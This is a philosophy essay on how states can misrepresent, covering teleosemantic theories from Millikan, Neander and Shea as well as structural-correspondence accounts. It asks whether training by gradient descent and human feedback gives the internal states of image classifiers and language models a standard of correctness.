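Cases like that of the hand do occur. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories, frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch many unsuitable things, including their own limbs. Neander's theory therefore allows for error, even though it does not count the frog's response to the pellet as a mistake.

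Neander argues that the contents her theory assigns fit the science of vision, which explains how animals detect visible features before it explains how they recognise anything useful. Shea objects that such contents explain failure poorly. If a frog moved to a place full of small dark things that weren't flies, it would do badly even though its signals would be accurate on Neander's theory.

Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures, supports Neander. A mutation gives some kimu an enjoyable brain state that responds to red, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "no snorf this way", although a kimu may never have met a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red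 flag. Pietroski finds this interpretation absurd. Shea accepts it for very simple creatures and suspects that people reject it because they imagine kimu with conscious experiences of red.

If training can give a network's states functions, theories like Millikan's and Neander's would disagree about the night-time cow. On a theory like Millikan's, what the direction means depends on when it helped for later layers to raise the score for "horse". It helped when there was a horse, so the direction would mean "horse" and the activation for the cow would be an error. On a theory like Neander's, the meaning depends on what the early layers came to respond to, which could be a certain outline that the horses in the training pictures shared. If the dim cow has the same outline, the activation is accurate, and the network goes wrong only when later layers raise the score for "horse" on the basis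 of the outline alone.

### Shea's task functions

Functions need not come from evolution. Millikan, Dretske and David Papineau all allow learning to supply them, and Shea builds it into his definition of a task function. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

- The system produces the outcome robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
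- Evolution, learning from feedback, or a contribution to the organism's own survival has stabilised the outcome, or someone designed the system to produce it.

Shea illustrates the idea with a device that moves along a line until it reaches a power source. Suppose the power source is 10 metres from the start. The device stores this target as *t* = 10 and keeps a running estimate *r* of its own position. Its speed depends on the difference *t* − *r*, so it keeps moving at 7 metres, where the difference is 3, and stops at 10 metres, where the difference is 0. If interference adds 2 to every estimate, the device stops at 8 metres, where *r* is already 10, and its battery runs down. It fails to reach the power source because *r* misrepresents its position.

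Stopping at 8 metres counts as a failure only because of the device's history. In one version of the example, the device resets its target at random until it happens to recharge, then keeps the target that worked. Reaching 10 metres becomes its task function through this learning. Shea thinks that if an earthquake in a workshop had thrown the same parts together, nothing would yet make stopping at 10 metres a success and stopping at 8 a failure.

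To find what a state represents, Shea looks for the correlation that most directly explains how the system performs its tasks. (He also allows relations other than correlation, such as the match between a map and a terrain.) He notes that a stronger correlation doesn't automatically take priority over a weaker one, so he can answer the calculation in bits. Suppose learning has stabilised the correct labelling of horses in the animal classifier. In 100 scenes, the horse direction is active 35 times, and each time the later layers raise the score for "horse". This leads to a correct label in the 30 scenes with horses and a wrong one in the 5 with cows. The weaker correlation, with horses, explains why the network succeeds when it does, while the stronger one holds in both the successes and the failures and so can't explain the difference between them.

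This answer is better than Dretske's learning period because it depends on which things made the response successful, not just on which things occurred. Cows at night never contributed to a success, whether or not the training pictures included any. But the answer assumes that the task is to label horses. If the feedback had also rewarded the label "horse" for dim cows, the 0.93-bit correlation would have explained the successes, and calling the cow a horse would not have been an error.

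### Indeterminate functions

Fodor doubted that selection could favor responding to one property over another when the two always occur together. He imagined a pond where all the flies, and nothing else, are small, dark and moving. Frogs there that snap at flies also snap at small, dark, moving things, so he thought one could describe the function of the frog's detector either as detecting flies or as detecting small, dark, moving things.

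Shea replies that selection is a causal process. What the frogs caught nourished them because it was a fly, not because it was small and dark. A similar reply seems to work against quus-like contents. The condition "food, until the year 2100" fits the whole history of frogs so far, but the date played no part in feeding any of them. Someone who still insisted on that condition would have to doubt causal explanations in general, not just meaning.

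The problem is harder when several properties all contribute to selection. Neander describes antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin, the substance that carries oxygen in the blood. It let them take up more oxygen, so they could move to higher ground, find richer pasture, stay healthier and have more offspring. Selection favoured the altered haemoglobin for all of these effects. Likewise, the frog's detector responded to small dark things, which helped the frog catch them and so get food. Millikan and Neander each have a rule for picking one link in this chain, but their rules pick different links. They can agree on the entire history of frogs, so that history alone doesn't determine which of them is right.

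Dretske raised a related difficulty using bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in their habitat leads down to sediment without oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, they swim up and die. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Millikan's approach favours the first reading, because the pull helped the bacteria only when it led them away from oxygen. Tyler Burge objects that the approach credits bacteria with representations that explain nothing about them.

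Some indeterminacy may be harmless. Shea's own theory leaves the content indeterminate between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", which he considers appropriate for such a simple system. The signal is wrong about the pellet on either reading. Whether a signal is wrong is indeterminate only in cases where the possible contents give different answers. For the animal classifier, however, "horse" and "horse or dim cow" give different answers about the dim cow, which is the case in question.

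### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles collide by chance and form an exact duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends can't tell them apart, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions come from history, then his heart isn't for pumping blood and his brain states have no content, so he wouldn't be making a mistake if he looked at a cow at night and said "horse". Many people find these conclusions hard to believe.

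Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition that Swampman has thoughts is wrong. Water turned out to be H₂O, even though in 1700 it was natural to think that there could be water without H₂O. If content likewise turned out to be a matter of history, Swampman's apparent thoughts would be like a liquid that only looks like water. Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics describes what content is in the actual world, so a merely possible creature is no counterexample. Peter Schulte objects that anyone who admits Swampman could have thoughts has given up on reducing content to selection.

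Shea makes this conclusion easier to accept by imagining two monkeys that appear by chance. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to its right. He argues that when they first appear, there is no substantial sense in which one is right and the other wrong. After a while, getting grapes has fed the first monkey and reinforced its way of reaching, so a standard of correctness exists. On this account, Swampman would have no states with content at first but would soon begin to have them.

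Other philosophers define function without reference to history. On one such theory, a part's function is the way parts of its type typically contribute to survival or reproduction. Hearts would then have the function of pumping blood even if the world had begun five minutes ago. But Rubner notes that if every heart suddenly became unable to pump, it is unclear whether the theory implies that they all malfunction or that hearts no longer have that function. Saying that they malfunction seems to make function depend on history again.

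### Errors that are useful

Even if misrepresentation is a failure of function, a state can be both wrong and useful, as false alarms show. Suppose that a beaver uses 1 unit of energy when it dives, but loses the equivalent of 100 units if it stays on the surface when a predator is near. Even if only 5 splashes in 100 coincide with danger, diving every time uses 100 units and avoids a loss of 500. Selection would favour beavers that splash this readily. The splash still means "danger" on Millikan's theory, because only the 5 useful dives explain why beavers respond as they do. The other 95 splashes are inaccurate, although every beaver is behaving as selection shaped it to.

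Shea accepts cases of this kind and concludes that misrepresenting is different from malfunctioning. An organism can also misrepresent something and succeed by luck, or represent everything correctly and fail because its surroundings are unfavorable.

Christopher Peacocke gives a more difficult example, in which an animal systematically represents predators 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, so it runs faster and is more likely to survive. On Millikan's theory, the state has been useful because it occurred when predators were 30 feet away, so it means "30 feet" and the useful error counts as an accurate representation.

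Shea's theory has the same result, which he defends for simple systems. If the state only makes the animal run at a certain speed, there is no reason to say that it means "20 feet". If the animal also used the state to aim stones and threw them 20 feet, that second use could support the content "20 feet", and one could then say that the animal exaggerates when it runs. This defence is plausible for an isolated state, but it limits what the theory can count as an error. A state can be wrong when it fails to match the condition that made its use beneficial, but not when the supposed mismatch itself produced the benefit. Rubner regards it as an open question whether theories of this kind can allow for normal, systematic misrepresentation.

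### Which senses of "intrinsic" survive

Under teleosemantics, a state's standard is not intrinsic in the most demanding sense, which requires that the standard depend on nothing outside the state. The usual historical form of the theory also implies that facts about the inside of a system at one moment cannot fix the standard, since Davidson and Swampman are alike inside but have different histories.

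But the standard is still intrinsic in the sense that it doesn't depend on an interpreter. If the frog's signal means "food here", its response to the pellet is wrong whether or not any biologist says so. Functions that come only from design are an exception because, as Shea acknowledges, they depend on the designer's mental states. Whether functional norms deserve to be called norms is a separate dispute.

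The theory also allows content to be original, since natural selection has no intentions from which content could derive. Learning is less clear, because other people often supply the feedback. Shea describes a child who learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile. Making the parent smile becomes a function of the clapping because the smiles reinforced the behaviour, whatever the parent took the clapping to mean. Another person can therefore help to create a function without their interpretation determining what it is.

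## Whether training gives a network's states functions

Learning can supply functions on Shea's account, so a network's states could have functions if training is the right kind of learning. On a historical theory of function, a part's past effects have to explain why it is there now. Whether a network's states meet this condition depends on how training changes the network's weights.

### How gradient descent changes weights

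Engineers train almost all neural networks by gradient descent. The procedure needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on an example. In the animal classifier, let *s* be the score for "horse", which the network converts into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the photograph's label is "horse", the loss is −ln *p*, which is close to 0 when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* falls towards 0. For any other label, the loss is −ln(1 − *p*).

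Suppose that early in training the next layer multiplies the strength along the horse direction by only 0.2, and ignores every other direction. One step on the daylight horse then goes as follows:

1. The strength is 5, so the score is 0.2 × 5 = 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.
2. The procedure calculates how fast the loss would change if the weight of 0.2 changed slightly. This rate is the gradient, here (*p* − 1) × 5 = −1.34. It is negative, so a higher weight would mean a lower loss.
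3. The procedure moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.13 to 0.33.
4. On the same photograph, the score would now be 1.67, the probability 0.84 and the loss 0.17.

If another direction had a strength of 1 for this photograph, its weight would rise from 0 to only 0.03. The weight of a direction with a strength of 0 would not rise. The size of each change therefore depends on the direction's strength.

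The procedure also works backwards through the earlier layers, which determine how active the direction is. Suppose the weight has reached 2, and the engineers add the picture of the cow at night, labelled "cow". The direction's strength of 4 on this picture gives a score of 8 and a loss of about 8. Lowering the strength by 1 would lower the loss by about 2, so the procedure adjusts the early layers to make the direction less active on this picture. It also lowers the weight.

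### Comparison with natural selection

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mutations arise whether or not they are useful | The loss determines the direction of each change |
| Retention | Useful variants leave more descendants | Each step replaces the old weights with slightly different ones |
| Credit | Whole organisms live or die, and useful parts spread over generations | Every weight gets its own adjustment at every step |
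| Population | Many individuals differ and compete | There is usually one network, which changes over time |

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein write in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the first difference is crucial to the comparison but irrelevant to teleosemantics. They argue that in both cases an optimisation process creates a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

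It does seem irrelevant whether the variation is random. In a theory of function, what matters is why a part has stayed, and hearts would still be for pumping blood if mutations had tended to produce better hearts. But optimisation alone can't be enough to give something a function. Water running down a hillside follows the steepest way down, as gradient descent does, and it cuts a channel that then carries more water and gets deeper. The channel's past effects explain why it is there, yet few people would say that it has a function it could fail to perform.

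One way to exclude the channel is to require competition between variants. This would also exclude most gradient descent, which calculates the effect of small changes to the weights without building the changed networks. But the requirement seems too strict, because a child can learn to clap without being selected from a population of children. A better way to exclude the channel is to require feedback on an outcome. The loss measures how far each answer is from its label, and training changes the weights accordingly, whereas nothing compares the water's route with a standard. On this view, training doesn't need a population to give states functions, but the source of the loss matters a great deal.

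Natural selection tends to remove parts that burden an organism and are no longer useful. Plain gradient descent, however, leaves a useless weight unchanged, because a weight that doesn't affect the loss has a gradient of zero. A direction that has survived training may therefore be left over from the random starting values. Engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if the training examples keep counteracting the shrinking. With weight decay, a direction's persistence is better evidence that it has been useful.

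### The case for functions

For the horse direction, the argument runs as follows:

1. During training, the direction was active for horses, and this raised the score for "horse" and lowered the loss.
2. Gradient descent therefore strengthened both the early weights that made the direction active for horses and the later weight that connected it to the score.
3. So the direction has its present causes and effects because it was active for horses.
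4. On a historical theory, being active for horses is therefore its function, and it fails to perform that function when it is active for a cow.

The first three steps describe how training works, and they hold whether or not anyone has named the direction or knows about it. The fourth step applies the same theory on which a rabbit's neurons have the function of registering dogs. It is therefore open to the same disputes, such as whether the direction's function is to register horses or the outlines by which the early layers detect them.

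A further complication is that gradient descent changes weights, while an activation is what the weights produce for one input, and it is gone when the network moves on to the next. The activation for this particular cow may never have occurred before, in which case it has no past effects that could explain why it occurs now. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, distinguishes the contents stored in a network's weights from the contents of the activations that pass through it. Goldstein and Levinstein draw a similar distinction between dispositional representations, which a model has all the time, and occurrent ones, which arise in response to a prompt.

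A defender of functions can argue that each activation gets its correctness condition from the weights that produced it. Each splash of a beaver's tail is also new, but beavers have a mechanism for splashing that exists because earlier splashes were useful. Likewise, the weights have the function of producing activity along the horse direction when there is a horse. The weights themselves needn't represent anything about the photograph. If they store a content, it is more like a general fact about what horses look like.

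Mallory also argues against looking for a single kind of vehicle. In a language model, he suggests, both directions and the distances between activations have content. Components called attention heads compare the activations for different words, which makes the distances available to the rest of the computation. A relation between activations can represent a relation between things only if some operation acts on it. This requirement fits the argument from training well, because gradient descent can't strengthen a pattern for its usefulness if the pattern has no effect on the output.

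### Functions that concern the world

The animal classifier receives photographs of horses, but many language models learn only from text, so training might give their states functions that concern only words. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, trace this worry to Stevan Harnad, who imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each symbol is defined only by other symbols. A language model turns words into vectors, or lists of numbers, but the same problem seems to arise if those numbers are connected only to other numbers.

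Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five things that researchers call grounding and argue that only one is relevant here, the connection between a representation and what it refers to. Cojocariu (2026) agrees on this point in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, but thinks the problem remains unsolved. Adding cameras or a body wouldn't automatically create this connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would link words to sights, but it would still have learned only from records.

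They think a state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has a suitable history of learning or selection. They argue that text can supply this information because the people who write it are in contact with the world. Most people know of enriched uranium only from what others say, yet their thoughts are about uranium. A language model is connected to uranium in the same way, through one more step.

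The second condition is harder to meet. A language model first learns, in pretraining, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. This can plausibly give its states functions that concern language. For example, a state that registers whether the subject is singular or plural helps the model continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and the state would be wrong if it registered this subject as singular. But Millière and Buckner (2026) report in their survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, that next-token prediction seems on its face unsuited to giving states functions that concern the world.

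Coelho Mollo and Millière find the missing function in a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and people rank the answers by standards that typically include truthfulness. Engineers train a second model to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The language model's immediate function is still to predict tokens, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it acquires the further function of producing true statements. It can have this function even if it often fails to perform it, just as beavers' alarms can have the function of warning of danger even if most of them are false.

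This stage also resembles natural selection more closely than pretraining does, since the model produces rival answers and the procedure makes the better ones more likely.

Goldstein and Levinstein think prediction may be enough. A model that has to continue a physics textbook would do better if it had some grasp of physics, so training it to predict words could favour states that track physical facts. They also cite a model that was trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello and developed states that track the board. In a 2026 summary of the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively accept that prediction may suffice in such cases, where fixed rules connect the text closely to what it is about.

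Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that, because a model was trained to minimise errors in predicting tokens, it only predicts tokens. They call this the redescription fallacy. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but hearts still have the function of pumping blood. The comparison shows that a state could track the world as a means to prediction, but not that any given state does.

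### A false but common sentence

Suppose a language model writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The sentence is false, but many people have written it. A reader may call it an error, as they would in an encyclopedia, but an encyclopedia is wrong only because of what its words mean to people. If training rewarded the model for predicting text, the model has done well by that standard. This is a serious difficulty for the view that training makes truth the model's own standard.

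Suppose the question "Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon?" is followed by "yes" on 80% of the web pages where it appears and by "no" on the other 20%. If the model gives "yes" the probability *q*, its average loss on these pages is −0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* is 0.8. Later, engineers train the model with a reward for true answers only, which conflicts with the earlier training because the true answer is "no".

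| Probability the model gives "yes" | Average loss in pretraining | Chance of a reward in later training |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.50 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1% | 3.69 | 99% |

Pretraining pushes the model towards the first row and away from the last, even though the last row is nearly always right about the Wall. Later training pushes the model back towards the last row.

The standard for an internal state can shift in the same way. Suppose a direction is active after this question and raises the probability of "yes". If it developed because "yes" was a likely continuation whenever it was active, its content is roughly "people say yes to this", and its activity here is accurate. If later training preserves the direction because it is active for true claims, such as that the Moon orbits the Earth, and so helps the model earn its reward, its content becomes something like "this claim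 is true". If it is still active for the question about the Wall, it now misrepresents the Wall, even if its strength is the same as before.

The difficulty therefore shows that a pretrained model's standard may concern text where a reader expects it to concern the world, not that the model has no standard of its own. If the content of the direction is "people say yes to this", the direction can still be wrong, for instance if it is active after a question to which people nearly always say no.

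It also applies more directly to what a model writes than to its internal states. Careful writers may say "no" where careless ones say "yes", so a state that registered the truth about the Wall could help a model predict both. When continuing a careless writer's text, the model would write "yes" even while that state correctly registered that the Wall isn't visible. But a state that registered only what each kind of writer tends to say would predict the text equally well. To decide between these two possibilities, one would need cases in which truth and common opinion differ and the model's state follows the truth.

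Further training may change how later layers respond to a direction without changing anything that activates it. On theories like Millikan's, where function depends on the consumer, the direction could still have a new function. On theories like Neander's, where function depends on what the producer came to respond to, it would probably keep the old one.

A larger problem is that people rank the answers, and some of them believe the myth. If they reward "yes" to the question about the Wall, the procedure strengthens the states that produced it. The raters' approval always explains the reward, whereas truth explains it only when they know the truth. One could reply that approval is only the nearest link in a chain, as smallness and darkness are for the frog, and that raters usually approve of true answers because they are true. But where the raters share a mistake, the procedure doesn't favour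 the true answer over the approved one. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is most convincing where the reward doesn't depend on opinion, for example when a program checks the answer to a sum.

### Whether training selects individual parts

Even if training gives a whole network a function, its parts may not have functions of their own. The loss depends only on the final output, and a network can produce the right output from parts that no one would choose separately. Suppose an animal classifier has a direction A that is active for cows at night and for horses, and a direction B that is active only for cows at night. The score for "horse" is twice the strength of A minus four times the strength of B.

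| Photograph | Strength of A | Strength of B | Score for "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse by day | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Cow at night | 4 | 4 | −8 |

The network classifies both animals correctly. The loss for the cow is close to zero, so training does little to stop A from responding to cows. A researcher who looked only at A might name it "horse" and conclude that it makes mistakes at night.

This shows that the function of one part depends on what the others do. The parts can still have functions, because gradient descent adjusts the weights behind A and B separately, according to the effect of each on the loss. Here A's function is probably to respond to both kinds of scene, and B's is to separate them. Neither function has to correspond to an ordinary word. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly alien, because the model's training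 history and conditions for success are so unlike ours.

### Errors that training never corrected

If the training pictures included no cows at night, the loss never penalised the horse direction for responding to one. Training may also leave this error in place when the pictures do include them. Suppose one picture in 10,000 shows a cow at night, with a loss of 8. This adds 0.0008 to the average loss. If 30% of the pictures show horses, and correcting the error would raise the loss on each of them by 0.003, the correction would add 0.0009 to the average. That is more than it would remove, so the network with the lowest loss would keep the error.

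A historical theory doesn't need training to penalize every error, though. If training formed the horse direction's connections because of horses and not because of the rare cow, its response to the cow is inaccurate even though the best available network would respond the same way. This reply is less secure where training never tested a difference, as with the adder that learned only from short numbers. The adder's history of rewards doesn't by itself extend the standard to longer numbers.

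If an error is instead defined as a response that further training would weaken, then whether the present activation is right or wrong depends on who trains the network next. Gradient descent would weaken the direction's response if the engineers added the cow with the label "cow", but it might strengthen the same response if the ranger retrained the network to count large animals. If nobody trained the network further, the activation would be neither right nor wrong.

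### Whether the functions are borrowed

Engineers choose the loss and the examples, so any resulting functions might be the engineers' rather than the network's. In comments on the summary by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wolfgang Stegemann argues that meaning enters a language model from outside, through the people who write the text, set the targets and interpret the outputs. Wojciech Kryszak compares the model to a PID controller, a simple device that can hold a car at a steady speed. Engineers tune the controller until it works, and he says that people judge success in both cases.

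Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that language models depend on people for their connection to the world, but they distinguish how a state came to have meaning from whether its meaning depends on an interpreter. The distinction matters when engineers make a mistake. Suppose they want a horse detector, but a software fault labels every cow at night "horse". Gradient descent then strengthens the horse direction's response to both animals. The response to a cow at night is wrong by the engineers' intention but right by the function that training supplied, because it helped to lower the loss. If the two standards can disagree, the one supplied by training can't simply be derived from the engineers' intention.

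The engineers' choices are still among the causes of the function, as a parent's smile is among the causes of a child's clapping. The defender may also have to grant that some state of a controller has a function, if feedback shaped it in the right way. That is less damaging than it sounds, since Shea already ascribes representations to a device that only moves along a line. But when engineers set a number by hand to stand for speed, its function comes from their intentions, so the reply works only for standards that training itself produced.

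### The same weights by chance

The Swampman case has an analogue for networks. Suppose a computer fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the weights of the trained animal classifier exactly. The two networks would produce the same activations and labels for the same photographs. But the horse direction in the random network has no history of lowering a loss, so on a historical theory its activity for the cow at night isn't an error.

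A match this exact won't happen in practice, since a network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. If it did, researchers could probe and intervene on both files without ever finding a difference. So if the theory is right, no experiment on a network's weights and activations alone can show that its states have functions. Researchers would also need to know how the network came about. An ordinary copy of the trained file is different, since it has its weights because the original had them, and it can share the original's history as offspring share their ancestors'.

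Shea replied that Swampman would soon acquire functions by learning, and Landau and Keren suggest that this reply may also help with AI systems. It doesn't obviously work for the random network, because engineers usually fix a network's weights before they put it to use. Without further training, the network could sort photographs correctly for years without any feedback that changed it. People might keep the file because it was useful, and its continued existence would then depend on its success, but this explanation would again rely on people's purposes.

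A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as genuine learning, which could give the model's states functions that last only as long as the prompt. Even a language model with random weights that happened to match a trained one could then acquire some standards during use. But the examples in a prompt show what a good answer looks like and don't usually include feedback on the model's own attempts, so it is doubtful that they stabilise a state because of its success, as Shea's theory requires.

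If someone finds it absurd that two identical networks could differ in whether they make mistakes, they have a reason to look for the standard of correctness in what a network does now. The later layers of both networks respond to the horse direction in exactly the same way.

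## Standards set by how a system uses its own states

If the trained classifier and its chance duplicate make the same mistakes, these must be mistakes because of something the two systems share now. They share their weights, the relations among their activations, and what later layers do with those activations. Maps offer an analogy for how such facts could set a standard, since a map of an island can be wrong about the coastline even if everyone has forgotten who drew it.

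### When a map is wrong

A map represents a region because relations among its parts match relations among places. Philosophers call such a match a structural correspondence. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes it as a way of assigning internal states to external things so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. An assignment *f* does this if, whenever state *a* stands in relation R to state *b*, *f*(*a*) stands in relation R* to *f*(*b*). R and R* can be different relations, such as "left of" on a paper map and "west of" in the region.

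Suppose a delivery robot serves four stops on a straight road running from west to east. It stores a number for each stop, and higher numbers should correspond to stops further east.

| Stop | Stored number | Distance east of the stable |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 1 | 0 km |
| Pond | 2 | 5 km |
| Mill | 3 | 3 km |
| Church | 4 | 8 km |

The robot chooses a direction by subtracting its current stop's number from its destination's number. It drives east if the result is positive and west if it is negative. The numbers give the right order for five of the six pairs of stops. The order is wrong for the pond and the mill, so the robot sets off the wrong way when travelling between them. Swapping the 2 and the 3 would correct the map.

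This account has a problem because structural correspondences are very easy to find. The stored numbers also perfectly match the reverse alphabetical order of the stops' names. If correspondence were enough for representation, the numbers would represent that order accurately while also representing the road inaccurately. They would also represent any four people, since one can always assign 1 to the shortest and 4 to the tallest. Williams agrees that correspondence alone would make almost any structure a representation, with no definite content.

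The usual reply is that only correspondences that a system exploits give its states content. Williams, who follows Shea here, divides this requirement into two conditions:

- **Causal sensitivity.** Later processing must respond to the relation among the internal states. If neurons differed slightly in colour, their shades might happen to match some pattern in the surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades.
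- **Success relevance.** The system's success at its task must depend on how good the match is. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but that wouldn't help to explain how frogs catch flies.

The robot meets both conditions for the road, because it subtracts the numbers and its journeys go better when the numbers match the road more closely. The alphabetical match fails the second condition, because if the villagers renamed the pond "the tarn", it would break and the robot would still drive exactly as before.

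This reply excludes most accidental matches, but it depends on what the robot's task is. Driving away from the mill is a failure only if the robot is supposed to reach the mill. Williams defines a system's tasks by its history of selection or learning, so on his account the chance duplicate of the animal classifier still has no standard. An account without history would have to define success by present facts, such as whether an outcome helps the system keep going. That may work for an animal, but a file of weights doesn't have to do anything to keep existing.

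### Correspondences in language models

Williams applies this account to language models that receive and produce only text. Like Harnad's Chinese dictionary, a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller suggests that such models can't represent the world. In it, a clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between two English speakers and learns to reply in place of one of them, although it has never encountered the coconuts they write about. Models might still represent the world through structural correspondence, because their states could mirror relations among things they have never encountered.

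Researchers have found such correspondences. In one study that Williams describes, they compared three language models' activations for colour words with a three-dimensional chart of the colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, although the match was modest. In another, they found directions along which the activations for events were ordered by date.

These matches could be a by-product of the text. If people use "navy" and "turquoise" in similar sentences, patterns of word use will mirror relations among colours. A model that relied only on word use would then match the colours too, without exploiting that match.

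Williams cites an experiment on capital cities as evidence of causal sensitivity. The researchers found that some models got from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular list of numbers to the activation. Adding the same list to the activations for other countries tended to move the model towards their capitals, such as Beijing for China, although it had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that models may compute the offset between one country and its capital and apply it to another country.

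An experiment on geography comes closer to testing success relevance. Researchers used a probe to estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two language models. They then shifted the activations towards or away from the values the probe associated with the city's true position. Shifting them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while shifting them closer helped only a little.

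Williams sees two gaps in this evidence. The models had learned only to predict text, so on his account they succeed by predicting text well, but the researchers counted true answers. As with the Great Wall, a false answer can be the most likely continuation. The researchers also didn't test whether the models relied on patterns of word use instead. Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to fit either real capitals or common word pairs, such as Australia and Sydney, to see which adjustment improves its performance more. Without such results, he concludes only that a text-based model could in principle exploit correspondences with the world.

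### Cummins on content and target

Someone can mark the wrong place on an accurate map. Suppose the animal classifier's activations form a good map of animals, with ponies near horses and cows further away, but the activation for the cow at night falls in the horse region. To call this activation an error, one also has to know that it was supposed to mark the animal in the photograph.

The philosopher Robert Cummins builds his theory of error on this distinction. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), he separates a representation's content from its target, which is what the system uses it to represent on a particular occasion. An error is a mismatch between the two. If a tourist uses a street map of Lyon to get around Marseille, the map's content is Lyon and its target is Marseille. Using the map in Marseille, however often, doesn't make it a map of Marseille. Similarly, the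 content of the night-time activation would be a horse and its target would be the animal in the picture, which is a cow.

Theories on which use determines content have the problem of separating the uses that give a state its content from the uses that are mistakes. Cummins avoids this problem because, on his view, how a representation is used doesn't affect its content.

Cummins makes the strongest claim to intrinsic content in this debate. According to Simms (2004), in *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, he holds that a representation's form determines what it represents, and that resemblance best explains how. Its content would then not depend on training, later layers or its surroundings. A copy of the classifier's activations in a spreadsheet of temperatures would have the same content. Such content would be intrinsic in close to the most demanding sense, and few other philosophers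 accept that representations have it.

The drawback is that form may not determine content very specifically. The robot's four numbers have the same structure as anything else arranged in a row of four, and the relations among a network's activations could match many things besides animals. A single strength of 4 along the horse direction has hardly any structure, so it is hard to see how it could resemble a horse.

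Simms also argues that resemblance is poorly suited to representing abstract properties, combining representations and keeping track of things that change. The word "tree" can do all this without looking like a tree. He suggests that some mental representations may have content because of their form, and others because of their role in thinking.

Intrinsic content also isn't enough for an intrinsic standard of correctness. The copy in the spreadsheet has no target, so it isn't wrong about anything. Cummins explains targets by the function of the mechanism that applies the representation. So whether the night-time activation is an error would still depend on what some part of the network is for, and we would need a theory of function to determine that.

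### Errors that the system can detect

A content can fail to match its target without the system detecting the mismatch. But the philosopher Mark Bickhard holds that a system has representations only if it can itself detect when it has applied one wrongly, a view that *What does it mean to represent?* (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022) develops. A person who mistakes a rope for a snake expects it to have scales and to be able to bite. If they look closer and find fibres, they can recognise their mistake.

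Bickhard objects to teleosemantics because a state's history lies outside the system and so can't affect what the system does with the state now. He also argues that only an outside observer could grasp this history, and that the observer's own representations would then need explaining. The second argument is weak, because a part can have a function without anyone grasping it, as the pineal gland did before anyone knew what it was for. The first argument is stronger if the question is whether a standard plays any part in how the system works.

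An ordinary classifier fails this test. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya imagine a network that estimates people's ages and has learned to respond to wrinkles, so it calls a young face with painted wrinkles "old". They argue that it hasn't made a mistake from its own perspective, because the face does show wrinkles and the network never expected anything further. For the same reason, the animal classifier makes no mistake of its own when it labels the night-time cow "horse".

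The case is different if the system makes a prediction that can fail. Suppose engineers put the classifier in a barn with a camera and a lamp. They add a part that takes the strength along the horse direction in the dark and multiplies it by 0.75 to predict the strength along a "mane" direction once the lamp is on. If the prediction is off by more than 1, the system withdraws the label "horse" and classifies the animal again.

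| Animal in the dark | Horse strength | Predicted mane strength | Mane strength in the light | Gap | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 4 | 3 | 2.9 | 0.1 | Keeps "horse" |
| Cow | 4 | 3 | 0.2 | 2.8 | Withdraws "horse" |

The system now treats the two cases differently, which is evidence that the horse direction means "horse" rather than "horse or dim cow". If it meant the latter, there would be no reason to predict a mane or to withdraw anything when the mane was missing. A duplicate of the system that arose by chance would behave the same way, so this evidence doesn't depend on the system's history.

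The prediction still doesn't single out "horse" as the content. It fits "animal with a mane" equally well, and a cow with a realistic false mane would pass the test. Engineers could add further tests, such as the sound of the animal's hooves, and each would reduce the number of candidate contents. But more than one would always remain, because some imitation could always pass every test in the system.

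### What the detector compares

When the lamp comes on, the system compares a predicted strength of 3 with a measured strength of 0.2. Both are numbers inside the system, so it never compares a state with a cow. The comparison is still informative because the measured strength depends on new light from the animal and not just on the horse direction. If the camera froze and kept sending the dark picture, the system would be checking that picture against itself, like the person in Wittgenstein's example who buys several copies of the same newspaper to check that what it says is true.

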